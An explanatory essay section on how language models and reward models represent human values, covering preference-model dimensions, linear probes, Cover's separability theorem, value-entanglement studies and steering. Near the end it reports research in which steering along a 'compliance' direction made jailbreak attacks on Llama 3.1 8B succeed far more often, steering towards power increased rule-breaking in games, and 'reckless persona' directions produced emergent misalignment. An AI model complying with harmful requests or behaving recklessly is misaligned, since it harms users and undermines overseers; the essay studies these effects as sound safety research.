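The team bases its case for many components on narrower qualities. With Gemma-2B, the trained scorer got 69.0% of the humour pairs right, and the best component got 96.4%. On user-friendliness, the figures were 50.6% and 79.8%.

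But the "best" component was chosen from 100 by its score on the test itself, and each category has fewer than about 100 pairs. On so small a test, a judge that is right 69% of the time in the long run will often score five points higher or lower. If all 100 components were as good as the trained scorer in each category and made independent errors, the highest score would be about 82% on humour and about 64% on user-friendliness. The observed results are well above both figures, so luck alone can't explain them, though it probably inflated them.

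Some other gains don't pass this check. The best component for linguistic creativity scored 88.5% against the trained scorer's 81.7%, but that gain is no more than luck would produce. The same is true of humour in the larger model, where the score rose from 89.3% to 95.2%. But the larger model's gain on user-friendliness, from 71.9% to 89.9%, is too big to be explained by luck alone.

Luo and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which they used five labelled examples from a category to weight each of the 100 principal components. With Gemma-2B, this raised average accuracy on the specific preferences from 71.4% to 90.0%. But 100 random directions, weighted in the same way, raised it to 84.8%, which is almost three-quarters of the gain, so most of the improvement came from having many directions and a few relevant examples. Principal components mattered more in Llama3-8B, where they reached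 93.1%, while the two kinds of random direction reached only 82.3% and 87.5%.

The number of components that helped depended on the task. For ordinary chat, most of the weight was on the first few components, while for safety and the harder chat questions it was spread much more evenly. Accuracy kept improving up to about 100 components. A single component may therefore be enough to tell a generally good answer from a bad one, but the results don't suggest that ten components cover everything people want from a chatbot.

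### Looking for differences between people

The "users" in that test were categories such as humour. To find out how many dimensions separate real people, researchers fit low-rank models.

If 1,000 people each score 10,000 answers, the resulting table has ten million scores. If mixtures of five shared patterns are enough to reproduce them, the table can be rebuilt from five weights for each person and five scores for each answer, or 55,000 numbers in total. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models. Because a chatbot can produce far too many answers to list, LoRe learns functions that compute an answer's scores from its embedding. For a new person, it keeps those functions and learns only the person's weights, which takes a few comparisons.

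The published accuracies for this method are unreliable. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues couldn't reproduce them in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026), and learned privately from the original team that a bug in the released data preparation had affected them.

Eldagla and colleagues built their own version to measure what the personal weights contribute. They split each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation. Setting all the deviations to zero leaves one reward function for the whole population, so any loss of accuracy comes from removing them.

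They tried this on Community Alignment, a dataset from a study of 15,000 people in five countries. They took 200 people from its English part who had each made at least 50 usable comparisons (the median was 225). An existing reward model predicted 64.0% of the held-out choices. The new model predicted about 67%, whether it used one pattern or 20. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point, which is within the noise.

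LoRe was about 61% accurate, worse than the existing reward model on the same data. It correctly predicted 99.5% of the choices it had trained on, so it had mostly memorised them. A model with many personal weights can therefore seem to show individual differences that do not appear in new choices.

Personal weights didn't help even for people with at least 200 or 250 comparisons, although ten dimensions should be visible after about 150, according to the bottleneck post. For 60 people who weren't in the training data, the shared direction again beat the existing reward model by about three points, but learning personal weights from five comparisons made the predictions about one point worse. The team also found no reliable benefit from personalization in PRISM, a dataset with participants from 75 countries but much less data on each one.

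A method can miss differences because it is too weak, so the team tested it on 60 invented people with known and conflicting preferences. Each person's own direction predicted 91% of choices, compared with 52% for a single shared direction. When the team added an artificial preference to PRISM's embeddings, the method found it, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

These checks show that the method can find differences present in the embeddings, but not that the embeddings preserve the ways real people differ. The embeddings came from a reward model, and ordinary training fits such a model to pooled preferences, which does little to preserve details on which people disagree. Suppose one daughter wants a frank prognosis and another wants to hear it gradually. If the encoder gives the two answers nearly the same embedding, no set of personal weights can capture the difference between the daughters'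 preferences.

The shared direction combines the reasons these 200 people prefer one answer to another, giving each a fixed weight, so the result doesn't mean that people have only one value. About a third of their choices remain unexplained. Some of those may be careless, and others may depend on the situation in ways that a fixed direction can't represent.

### What the choices can reveal

The answers people choose between also limit how many dimensions researchers can find. If both answers tell the daughter gently that her father is dying, her choice reveals nothing about how she weighs honesty against comfort. Community Alignment identified this problem in earlier datasets, whose answers were too alike to reveal even well-known differences in people's values. It therefore had models write deliberately varied answers for people to compare.

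It also matters whose preferences are studied. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes a similar low-rank method, which was evaluated by volunteers who were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT, with a focus on science and engineering. A few factors might describe that group's preferences well but miss much of how a hospital's patients differ from one another.

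Sparse autoencoders offer another way to search. They rewrite an embedding as a long list of features, nearly all zero for any given text, so researchers can try to name the few that are active. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Rajiv Movva, Smitha Milli and colleagues applied them to seven preference datasets. A small number of understandable features accounted for most of what a less transparent model could predict. But a preference could reverse from one dataset to another. For example, Reddit users liked jokes and informality, while PRISM annotators disliked them.

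Movva and colleagues also improved their predictions on Community Alignment by giving annotators personal weights on the more subjective features. This seems to conflict with the finding that personal weights add nothing. The most likely explanation is that the two teams used different encoders and gave people different things to disagree about, so the number of dimensions on which people appear to differ depends partly on the method. It would be risky for the hospital to conclude from one failed search for differences that every family wants the same answers.

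Naming a learned direction is harder than finding it. A common approach is to have a model write texts with and without a concept, such as honesty, and use the average difference between their embeddings as that concept's direction. Eldagla and colleagues found that these directions changed with the model that wrote the texts, by more than the similarities the researchers were trying to measure. An auditor who reported that a preference direction was "mostly about honesty" could get a different result with examples written by another model.

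### A case for many dimensions

In *High-Dimension Human Value Representation in Large Language Models*, Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a few dimensions can't adequately represent the values of language models, and that surveys such as Schwartz's explore only a small part of the space. Their alternative, UniVaR, is an encoder with 137 million parameters that turns a model's answers to value-related questions into a long list of unnamed numbers.

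To train it, the team collected 87 values from five established sources, including Schwartz's theory and the World Values Survey. Language models wrote 50 questions about each value, and people removed the irrelevant ones, leaving 4,296. The team paraphrased these questions, translated them into up to 25 languages, put them to language models, and translated the answers back into English. This produced about a million question-answer pairs.

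The team treated each combination of a model and a language, such as ChatGPT in Chinese, as having its own values. During training, the encoder receives two sets of answers from the same combination and learns to give them similar positions, while pushing answers from other combinations away. The team hoped that wording would vary from question to question while values stayed the same, so that the encoder would keep the values and drop the wording.

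To test it, the team had a simple classifier guess which of 127 combinations an answer came from. Random guessing would be right 0.8% of the time. The classifier was right 20.4% of the time with UniVaR's coordinates, compared with 4.0% with the best ordinary text embedding. On questions unrelated to values, such as programming tasks, UniVaR's accuracy fell to about 2.6%, which suggests it doesn't simply recognise each model's general writing style.

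However, the advantage depends on the classifier. The 20.4% comes from a method that looks up the most similar known answers. With a trained weighted sum of the coordinates, UniVaR scored 18.7% and the best ordinary embedding 11.8%. Much of the information was therefore already in the ordinary embedding, but in a form that was harder to use by looking up similar answers.

UniVaR also depends on the kind of list it is meant to replace. Its training questions were based on 87 named values drawn from five sources, so a value missing from all five was unlikely to affect the coordinates. Cahyawijaya and colleagues acknowledge that the list isn't exhaustive and say that future lists can extend it.

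A deeper problem is that the encoder learns to tell models apart. In an earlier version of the paper, Cahyawijaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) state that training makes answers from the same model similar and answers from different models dissimilar. If every chatbot refuses to deceive a dying man's daughter, that refusal doesn't help to identify any of them, so training doesn't push the encoder to represent it. But a habit of adding three warnings to every moral answer helps a great deal, whether or not it expresses a value. The programming questions don't rule out that the encoder picks up such habits, because some may appear only when a model discusses morality.

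UniVaR's map places Chinese near Japanese and Korean, and German near French and Spanish, which fits familiar cultural groupings. These positions could also reflect traces that languages leave in translated text, though Cahyawijaya and colleagues report that UniVaR picks up fewer of these traces than other embeddings do. The study compared UniVaR only with general text embeddings, not with a set of ten or 19 value scores. It therefore shows that a specially trained representation can distinguish models better than a general one, but not how much information a short list of values would lose.

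### What the encoder already knows

The large and small numbers in this debate mostly describe different parts of the same system. The shared direction that Eldagla and colleagues found consists of 4,096 weights, which are meaningful only when applied to embeddings from a reward model with 8 billion parameters.

A good encoder can also make values quicker to learn. In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2024), Andrea Wynn, Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths had simulated agents choose among actions described in words, with people's value judgments as rewards. The agents learned the values faster, and made fewer harmful choices while learning, when their sense of which actions are similar was closer to people's. An agent that already groups a comforting lie with other deceptions will apply one correction about the lie to all of them, whereas an agent that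 groups the lie with kind remarks may learn from the same correction to stop being kind.

In a 2023 post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already judge ordinary moral situations about as well as most people. He concluded that developers could get a usable function for rating outcomes roughly as people would by asking the model, without writing a definition of what is good. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, had expected such a function to be very hard to specify, according to Barnett.

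Yudkowsky and other critics replied that they had always expected a capable AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was making it act on them. Barnett answered that he meant more than internal understanding, because people can ask GPT-4 a question and use its verdict to judge or train another system.

The two sides also disagreed about whether "values" means motives that evolution built into people or principles that people learn from their culture to endorse. The human writing used to train a model contains many expressions of the learned principles. Predicting what people say they approve of may be a poor way to discover the evolved motives, which might require working backwards from behaviour to the goals that produced it.

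Barnett has a good argument against the view that people must write down all of human values by hand. It doesn't count against the complexity-of-value thesis, because that thesis is compatible with a short recipe for learning values and because his function is itself an enormous language model. Once a model has the relevant concepts, a few examples or a sentence may be enough to pick them out, which is an improvement on listing every exception to a rule about lying.

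Most of the evidence for that advance comes from ordinary cases. A hospital could reasonably use such a model to flag any of its chatbot's answers that seem cruel or dishonest. But training the chatbot to maximise the model's rating would bring back the risk of over-optimisation.

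## What does linear separability inside a language model show?

A language model can judge ordinary moral cases well even if no one knows how its activations represent right and wrong. To find out, researchers often check whether a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, a hyperplane in more) can separate the activations for one kind of text from those for another. If a boundary does this without error, the two kinds are linearly separable. Such boundaries are easy to find in a large model, sometimes so easy that finding one shows little about how the model represents right and wrong.

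### Promises to help and promises to harm

Suppose a man promised to help his neighbour move house. Keeping the promise is right and breaking it is wrong. If he instead promised to help someone beat the neighbour up, keeping it is wrong and breaking it is right. Two coordinates describe all four cases, one for whether he keeps the promise and one for whether he promised to help the neighbour or hurt him.

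| Case | Kept | Helpful | Product | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a promise to help | 1 | 1 | 1 | right |
| Breaks a promise to help | −1 | 1 | −1 | wrong |
| Keeps a promise to harm | 1 | −1 | −1 | wrong |
| Breaks a promise to harm | −1 | −1 | 1 | right |

The four cases are the corners of a square centered on the origin, with the two right cases at opposite corners. No straight line can separate the right cases from the wrong ones. Such a line would correspond to a weighted sum of the two coordinates plus a constant, with a positive total for each right case and a negative total for each wrong one. The coordinates of opposite corners cancel out, so each pair's totals add up to twice the constant. The constant would therefore have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible.

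Adding the product of the two coordinates as a third coordinate solves the problem. The product is 1 for both right cases and −1 for both wrong ones, so a plane at height zero separates them. This is the same fix as adding an interaction term to an additive value model.

The moral question is no simpler, because someone had to combine the two facts before drawing the boundary. If right and wrong are separable in a model's activations, its earlier layers may have computed combinations like this one. But the activations may have so many dimensions that a boundary exists for almost any division of the texts, including a meaningless one.

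### How much a perfect fit proves

There are 2^*N* ways to label *N* points "right" or "wrong". The number of these labellings that a hyperplane in *d* dimensions can reproduce is

2 × [C(*N* − 1, 0) + C(*N* − 1, 1) + … + C(*N* − 1, *d*)]

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *n*. The formula assumes that the points are in general position, which in a plane means that no three of them are on one line. It is known by the name of the information theorist Thomas Cover, although Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, credits several earlier authors with proofs. His version counts only boundaries through the origin. *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) gives the version above, which allows the boundary to be anywhere.

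*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) explains the proof, which adds one point at a time. If a boundary that fits the old labels can pass exactly through the new point, a tiny shift puts the point on either side, so the old labelling produces two new ones; otherwise it produces only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point reduces the problem by one dimension, so the number of separable labellings for the larger set is the old number in *d* dimensions plus the old number in *d* − 1. Three points have 8 separable labellings in a plane and 6 on a line, so four points in a plane have 14.

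Four points can be labelled right or wrong in 16 ways, and a line can separate right from wrong in all but two of them. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are the promise example and the same example with right and wrong swapped.

The share of labellings that a hyperplane can reproduce rises quickly with the number of dimensions. For 100 points in ten dimensions, it can reproduce about 3.5 × 10¹³ of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ labellings, or about one in 36 million billion. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of some models with about 8 billion parameters, it can reproduce all of them. Suppose a researcher finds a hyperplane that perfectly separates such a model's activations for 50 honest answers from those for 50 dishonest ones. If the points are in general position, a hyperplane would also have separated them perfectly had the researcher labelled the answers by tossing a coin.

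Cover calculated that a linear classifier has a capacity of about two points per adjustable weight. In 4,096 dimensions there are 4,097 weights, including the constant, so 8,194 randomly labelled points are separable half the time. He also showed that a perfect fit may be weak evidence about the next case. With only 100 labelled answers, some perfect boundaries put a new answer on the honest side and others on the dishonest side. Even with ten labelled answers per dimension, about one new answer in nine would remain ambiguous if the labels were chosen at random from the separable labellings. He left out that texts of the same kind tend to cluster and that training often puts the boundary in the middle of the gap, both of which help in practice.

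Real activations are also rarely in general position. If the four points in the plane lie on one line, for example, a boundary can reproduce only 8 labellings instead of 14. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) extends Cover's theory to data of this kind and shows that the capacity is twice the smallest number of dimensions that any one part of the data spans, however many dimensions the surrounding space has. If the activations for nurses' answers spanned only 50 dimensions, the capacity would be about 100, and a perfect fit to 1,000 answers would be strong evidence of a real pattern. Researchers seldom know this number in advance, so they need to test the boundary on answers not used to fit it and repeat the procedure with shuffled labels.

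### Reading a direction and changing it

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a text has a given concept. The researcher feeds labelled texts into the model, records the activations at one layer, and adjusts a set of weights until the weighted sum of the activations is high for texts with the concept and low for the others. The weights define a direction in the activation space.

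A difference-of-means direction is quicker to compute. It is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. If honest answers have an average activation of (4, 1) and dishonest ones have (1, 1), the difference is (3, 0), so honesty lies along the first coordinate.

Researchers check whether the model relies on the direction by changing its activations while it runs. Ablation removes the component along the direction, so if the direction is the first axis, an activation of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Steering adds a multiple of the direction, which might turn (3, 4) into (6, 4). If the model's answers change as expected, and a random direction of the same size has no such effect, the model probably uses the information.

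A value is readable if a probe can predict it in new texts, and the model uses it if changing the probe's direction changes the model's answers. Neither result guarantees that the value is faithfully represented, because the direction would also have to pass the four tests for a value space, including keeping distinct values apart.

Information can be readable inside a model without having an obvious effect on its output. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) looked for directions for facts such as "Paris is part of France". They learned their mappings on some branches of a hierarchy, such as Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and tested them on others, such as Asia and Africa. They then tried to change the model's prediction from France to Germany by subtracting the direction for France and adding the one for Germany.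 For categories of living things in Qwen3 14B, the directions identified the right category 80% of the time, but the edits changed the prediction as intended only 12% of the time. The model may still use the information through a mechanism that the edits missed. But an auditor who had seen only the 80% figure would probably have overestimated how much control the directions give over the output.

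### Straight boundaries and curved concepts

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which every feature is a direction, from a weak form, in which only some are. Probes have found directions for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal and much else, and changing a model's activations along these directions often changes its behaviour. But *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the strong form is "almost certainly false", though many features are approximately linear over a useful range.

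*Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for the weak form. The team gave 11 models the abstracts of papers from six scientific fields and looked for a hyperplane separating each of the 15 pairs of fields. In the later layers of the larger models, most pairs were perfectly separable. The usual exception was computer science and electrical engineering, which share much of their vocabulary. Other pairs remained highly separable after the team masked 50–60% of the words that might identify the field.

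To avoid trivial fits, the team left out two fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts, because some of the models have more dimensions than that. The remaining fields had up to 20,000 abstracts each. If two fields with 20,000 abstracts each were labelled at random, they would not be linearly separable in 4,096 dimensions, so the boundaries probably reflect real differences between the fields.

Saglam and colleagues found similar boundaries between harmless requests, harmful requests and attempts to trick the model. A small non-linear classifier trained on the activations identified the type of request 96.7% of the time, which shows that harmfulness can be read from those models' activations. The team also found that a question's activations with a one-sentence instruction to reason step by step were separable from its activations without it. Adding the average difference between the two to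 the activations reliably made the model reason step by step, so the model uses that direction. But these findings don't establish that honesty and compassion have separate directions.

Days of the week are a well-known exception to the strong form. According to the survey, some models arrange them in a circle, which makes sense because Sunday comes just before Monday. A single direction can't preserve this order because it would put two neighboring days at opposite ends. But a straight line can separate any one day from the other six, so a successful probe for "Monday" doesn't show that the days form a one-dimensional scale. Likewise, a successful probe for "security" wouldn't rule out a circle like Schwartz's.

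Moral concepts may also need several dimensions. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) cites studies suggesting that refusal and truthfulness do. A probe for honesty might then detect outright lies but miss a nurse who misleads someone using only true statements.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) splits the hypothesis into two claims, that features are stored as directions and that they can be read with a weighted sum. It proves that even if both are required, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so a layer with 4,096 activations can store more than 4,096 concepts.

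*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. This matters for claims about similarity because stretching one axis of the activation space changes the angles between directions, even though a flat boundary stays flat and still separates the same texts. For example, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but tripling the first coordinate leaves them only about 37 degrees apart. Two values can therefore look related or unrelated depending on the scale of the axes, while a probe can detect each one equally well either way.

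### Early directions for wellbeing and morality

*Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (Freire, Tan and Emmons, 2023) looks for a direction in language models' embeddings that tracks how pleasant an experience is. The test used pairs of short descriptions, such as a new toothbrush with soft bristles and one whose bristles hurt the gums. The first principal component of one model's embeddings correctly identified the more pleasant experience in 73.7% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. An older language model trained on the whole dataset did only slightly better, at 74.6%.

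As with the Decomposed Reward Models, labels mainly determined which end of the component was pleasant. Accuracy improved with more components, then levelled off somewhere between 10 and 50. Pleasantness can therefore be partly read along one direction, though the team didn't change the embeddings to test whether a model uses that direction.

In *Value as Semantic Embedding*, Leshinskaya and Chakroff tried to extract moral value and personal benefit separately from GPT-3.5's embeddings. They could distinguish both from an unrelated attribute but not properly from each other. Winning the lottery got a high moral score and losing one's wallet got a low one, even though neither event is morally good or bad. The embeddings contained a readable signal for goodness, but it mixed moral value with personal benefit.

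### Good deeds, good grammar and expensive watches

Leshinskaya returned to the problem with newer models. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) asked whether models distinguish between moral, grammatical and economic goodness. They wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral, such as selling counterfeit cancer medication or donating a kidney to a stranger. They produced four versions of each, with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, so that moral value and grammatical quality varied independently across the 68 sentences.

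A second set of 68 sentences used the same actions but added an irrelevant object whose price ranged from low to high. For example, while donating the kidney, the narrator notices a $25 Casio on a nurse's wrist in one version and a $7,500 Omega in another.

Two groups of 67 native English speakers rated the first set from −10 to +10, one group for morality and the other for grammar. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.05, so people judged the grammar almost independently of the deed. The team gave the same tasks to a wide range of models. The correlation between a model's moral and grammatical ratings was 0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B, 0.40 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.39 in Qwen2.5 72B. The large closed models did not mix up morality and grammar in this way.

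Models rated morality much as people did, whatever the grammar, but they gave lower grammar ratings to sentences about bad deeds. Qwen2.5 7B gave an average grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatically perfect sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to an equally grammatical one about spending retirement savings on clean water.

The table gives correlations for four of the models. A model that distinguished between the kinds of value would have high correlations in the "grammar" and "price" columns and correlations near zero in the two "morality" columns.

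| Model | Grammar rating with human grammar rating | Grammar rating with human morality rating | Economic rating with price | Economic rating with human morality rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |

The economic results look worse, and they include small closed models such as GPT-5.4 nano. Qwen2.5 7B's economic ratings followed the morality of the deed far more closely than the price of the object. But nobody asked people for economic ratings, so we don't know how well they would have ignored the deed. The task was also less clear. Cho and colleagues say models had to rate the economic value of each sentence, and a model could reasonably have counted the value of a kidney or a water project, not just the price of a watch.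 The grammar results are therefore stronger evidence of confusion.

Bad deeds and bad grammar could also be correlated because both are unusual in the training text. To test this, the team measured perplexity, which is higher for text that a model predicts less well. When they chose sentences with similar perplexity at every level of grammar, the correlation in Qwen2.5 7B was still 0.40, so unusual wording can't explain most of the effect.

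The team then made a morality direction inside the open models by subtracting the average activations for 48 bad actions from those for 48 good ones. Any division of 96 sentences is likely to be linearly separable in a space with thousands of dimensions, so they checked the direction on 464 new moral scenarios that people had already rated. It tracked those ratings but not unrelated attributes, such as the size of animals. They built and checked directions for grammar and economic value in a similar way.

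Positions along the morality and grammar directions were strongly correlated. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation peaked at 0.75 in layer 21. Positions along the morality and economic directions had a correlation of 0.37 at layer 9 but −0.80 at layer 17. An auditor who read only one layer could therefore conclude that the model associates goodness with expensive things or with cheap ones, depending on the layer.

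Finally, the team changed the models' activations along the morality direction while the models rated grammar and economic value. Simple ablation gave unreliable results in their checks, so they used "double ablation", which reverses the activation's component along the direction instead of removing it. In the earlier example, (3, 4) would become (−3, 4). Applying this to the middle layers brought the grammar ratings closer to people's. At the best layer, it also raised the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's economic ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55. It had little effect on ratings of unrelated attributes.

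These interventions are good evidence that the models use moral information when they judge grammar and price, but they are less convincing as a way to correct the bias. If moral value added a bonus to every economic rating, reversing it should produce the opposite bias, not an accurate rating. Perhaps the reversal at one layer cancels moral information that enters at other layers. The reversal also damaged the models' moral judgment, so a hospital couldn't leave it on in a chatbot that talks to families. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's fell from 0.92 to 0.68.

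These models contain a readable representation of morality and use it, and their moral ratings are close to people's. But the space fails the test of distinction because moral value affects how the models represent other kinds of value. Cho and colleagues found the same overlap in models that had not yet been trained on human feedback. They suspect it comes from ordinary text, where people use "good" for deeds, meals and sentences alike.

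### Schwartz's values as directions

In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of finding directions for all ten of Schwartz's values. For the "intrinsic" directions, they collected models' answers to more than 26,000 real user questions without telling the models what to value. A second model sorted the answers by whether they expressed a particular value, and the team took the difference between the two groups' average activations. For the "prompted" directions, they did the same after instructing the models to prioritise the value.

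On Schwartz's six-point questionnaire, steering with the intrinsic directions raised Qwen2.5 7B's score for the chosen value by an average of 1.74 points across five languages, and steering with the prompted ones raised it by 2.21. The team had found the directions using English text, but they also worked in Chinese and Korean, which suggests that they capture more than particular English words. In a benchmark of text-based games, steering towards power increased power-seeking and rule-breaking, while steering towards benevolence reduced both. So the values can be read from the model, and the directions affect the model's behaviour.

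The intrinsic and prompted directions for a value overlap only partly. When Han and colleagues removed from each prompted direction everything it shared with its intrinsic counterpart, the remainder still raised questionnaire scores by 1.62 points. The ten remainders point in roughly the same direction, which suggests that they have little to do with any particular value. The team proposes that they represent compliance with instructions.

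To test this, the researchers steered models along this common direction while giving them harmful requests and instructions to comply. In Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate of such attacks on one benchmark rose from 13.3% to 97.2%. A hospital that used a prompted "benevolence" direction to make its chatbot kinder might also make it easier to misuse, because the direction contains more than the benevolence the researchers asked for.

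The part shared by the intrinsic and prompted directions looks more like Schwartz's theory. Its first two principal components explain 72.5% of the variation among the ten values, and similar values tend to be close together on the resulting map. The map matches Schwartz's circle fairly well for his four broad groups of values, and less closely, though still better than chance, for the ten separate values.

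This partial match supports the claim that models represent relations among values, but it doesn't independently confirm the theory. A language model used the theory's categories to sort the answers, and one answer can express several neighbouring values. If many answers that express universalism also express benevolence, the average activations for the two values will be similar for that reason alone.

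### Predicting side effects from a map

If directions capture how values are related, they should help predict what happens when developers train a model on one value. The blog post *may research note* reports a test of this. The researchers trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, each on one of nine rules, including bans on white lies and stereotypes. They measured how well each copy followed the other eight rules.

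They scored each change as a share of the possible improvement. For example, if a model avoids false impressions in 60% of cases before training against white lies and 80% after, it has gained 20 of a possible 40 points, for a score of 0.5. For each pair of rules, they compared this score with the cosine similarity of the two rules' directions, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

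The rank correlation was about 0.32, higher than the correlation from comparing embeddings of the rules' wording. Predicting the side effects from those of a different model trained on the same rules gave about 0.63. So the directions contain some information about side effects but miss much of what is predictable. The 72 pairs also all come from the same nine rules, so they provide less evidence than 72 independent pairs would.

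The researchers also mapped the directions for 20 broader values, taken from statements that members of the public had rated for an AI constitution. Duties to do good fell into one cluster and duties to avoid harm into another, and the pattern of similarities between values was much the same in two models. However, the team couldn't reliably produce the directions in a third model. The shared pattern suggests that the values are readable in the first two models, but there is no human map to compare it with, so it can't show that the models represent the values faithfully.

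A map like this could give the hospital an early warning. If the directions for avoiding white lies and for comforting people pointed in opposite ways, the hospital would have a reason to check whether training against white lies had made its chatbot colder. It would still have to run the check, because a correlation of 0.32 is too weak to predict the result reliably.

### A direction for recklessness

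The clearest evidence that a model uses a direction comes from research on emergent misalignment, Betley and colleagues' finding that misbehaviour can spread from one narrow task. Cho and colleagues cite several 2025 studies that traced different kinds of this misbehaviour to a few shared directions, and sometimes to just one.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) looked for such directions in Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same text twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. Because the text was identical, the difference in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf found four directions in each of four unrelated subject areas, and these sets overlapped 657 times as much as random sets would.

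Nadaf then trained the model on harmful examples while removing the shared directions from its activations. Broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the shared directions to the original model, without any harmful training, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Adding a random direction of the same size did not change the rate.

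Cover's theorem makes controls like these necessary, and they leave little doubt that this model uses the directions. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach, so the method may have blocked more than the spread of bad behaviour. Editing the weights after training didn't remove the problem, and all the results come from a single model.

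The directions also contain very little information about what good behaviour is. They can shift answers about medicine, money and code because the rest of the model already contains what a reckless person might say about each, just as the one-number signal for "elephant" relies on the reader knowing what elephants are. A chatbot at the most careful end of this scale could still tell the daughter a gentle lie, because a careful speaker might do the same.
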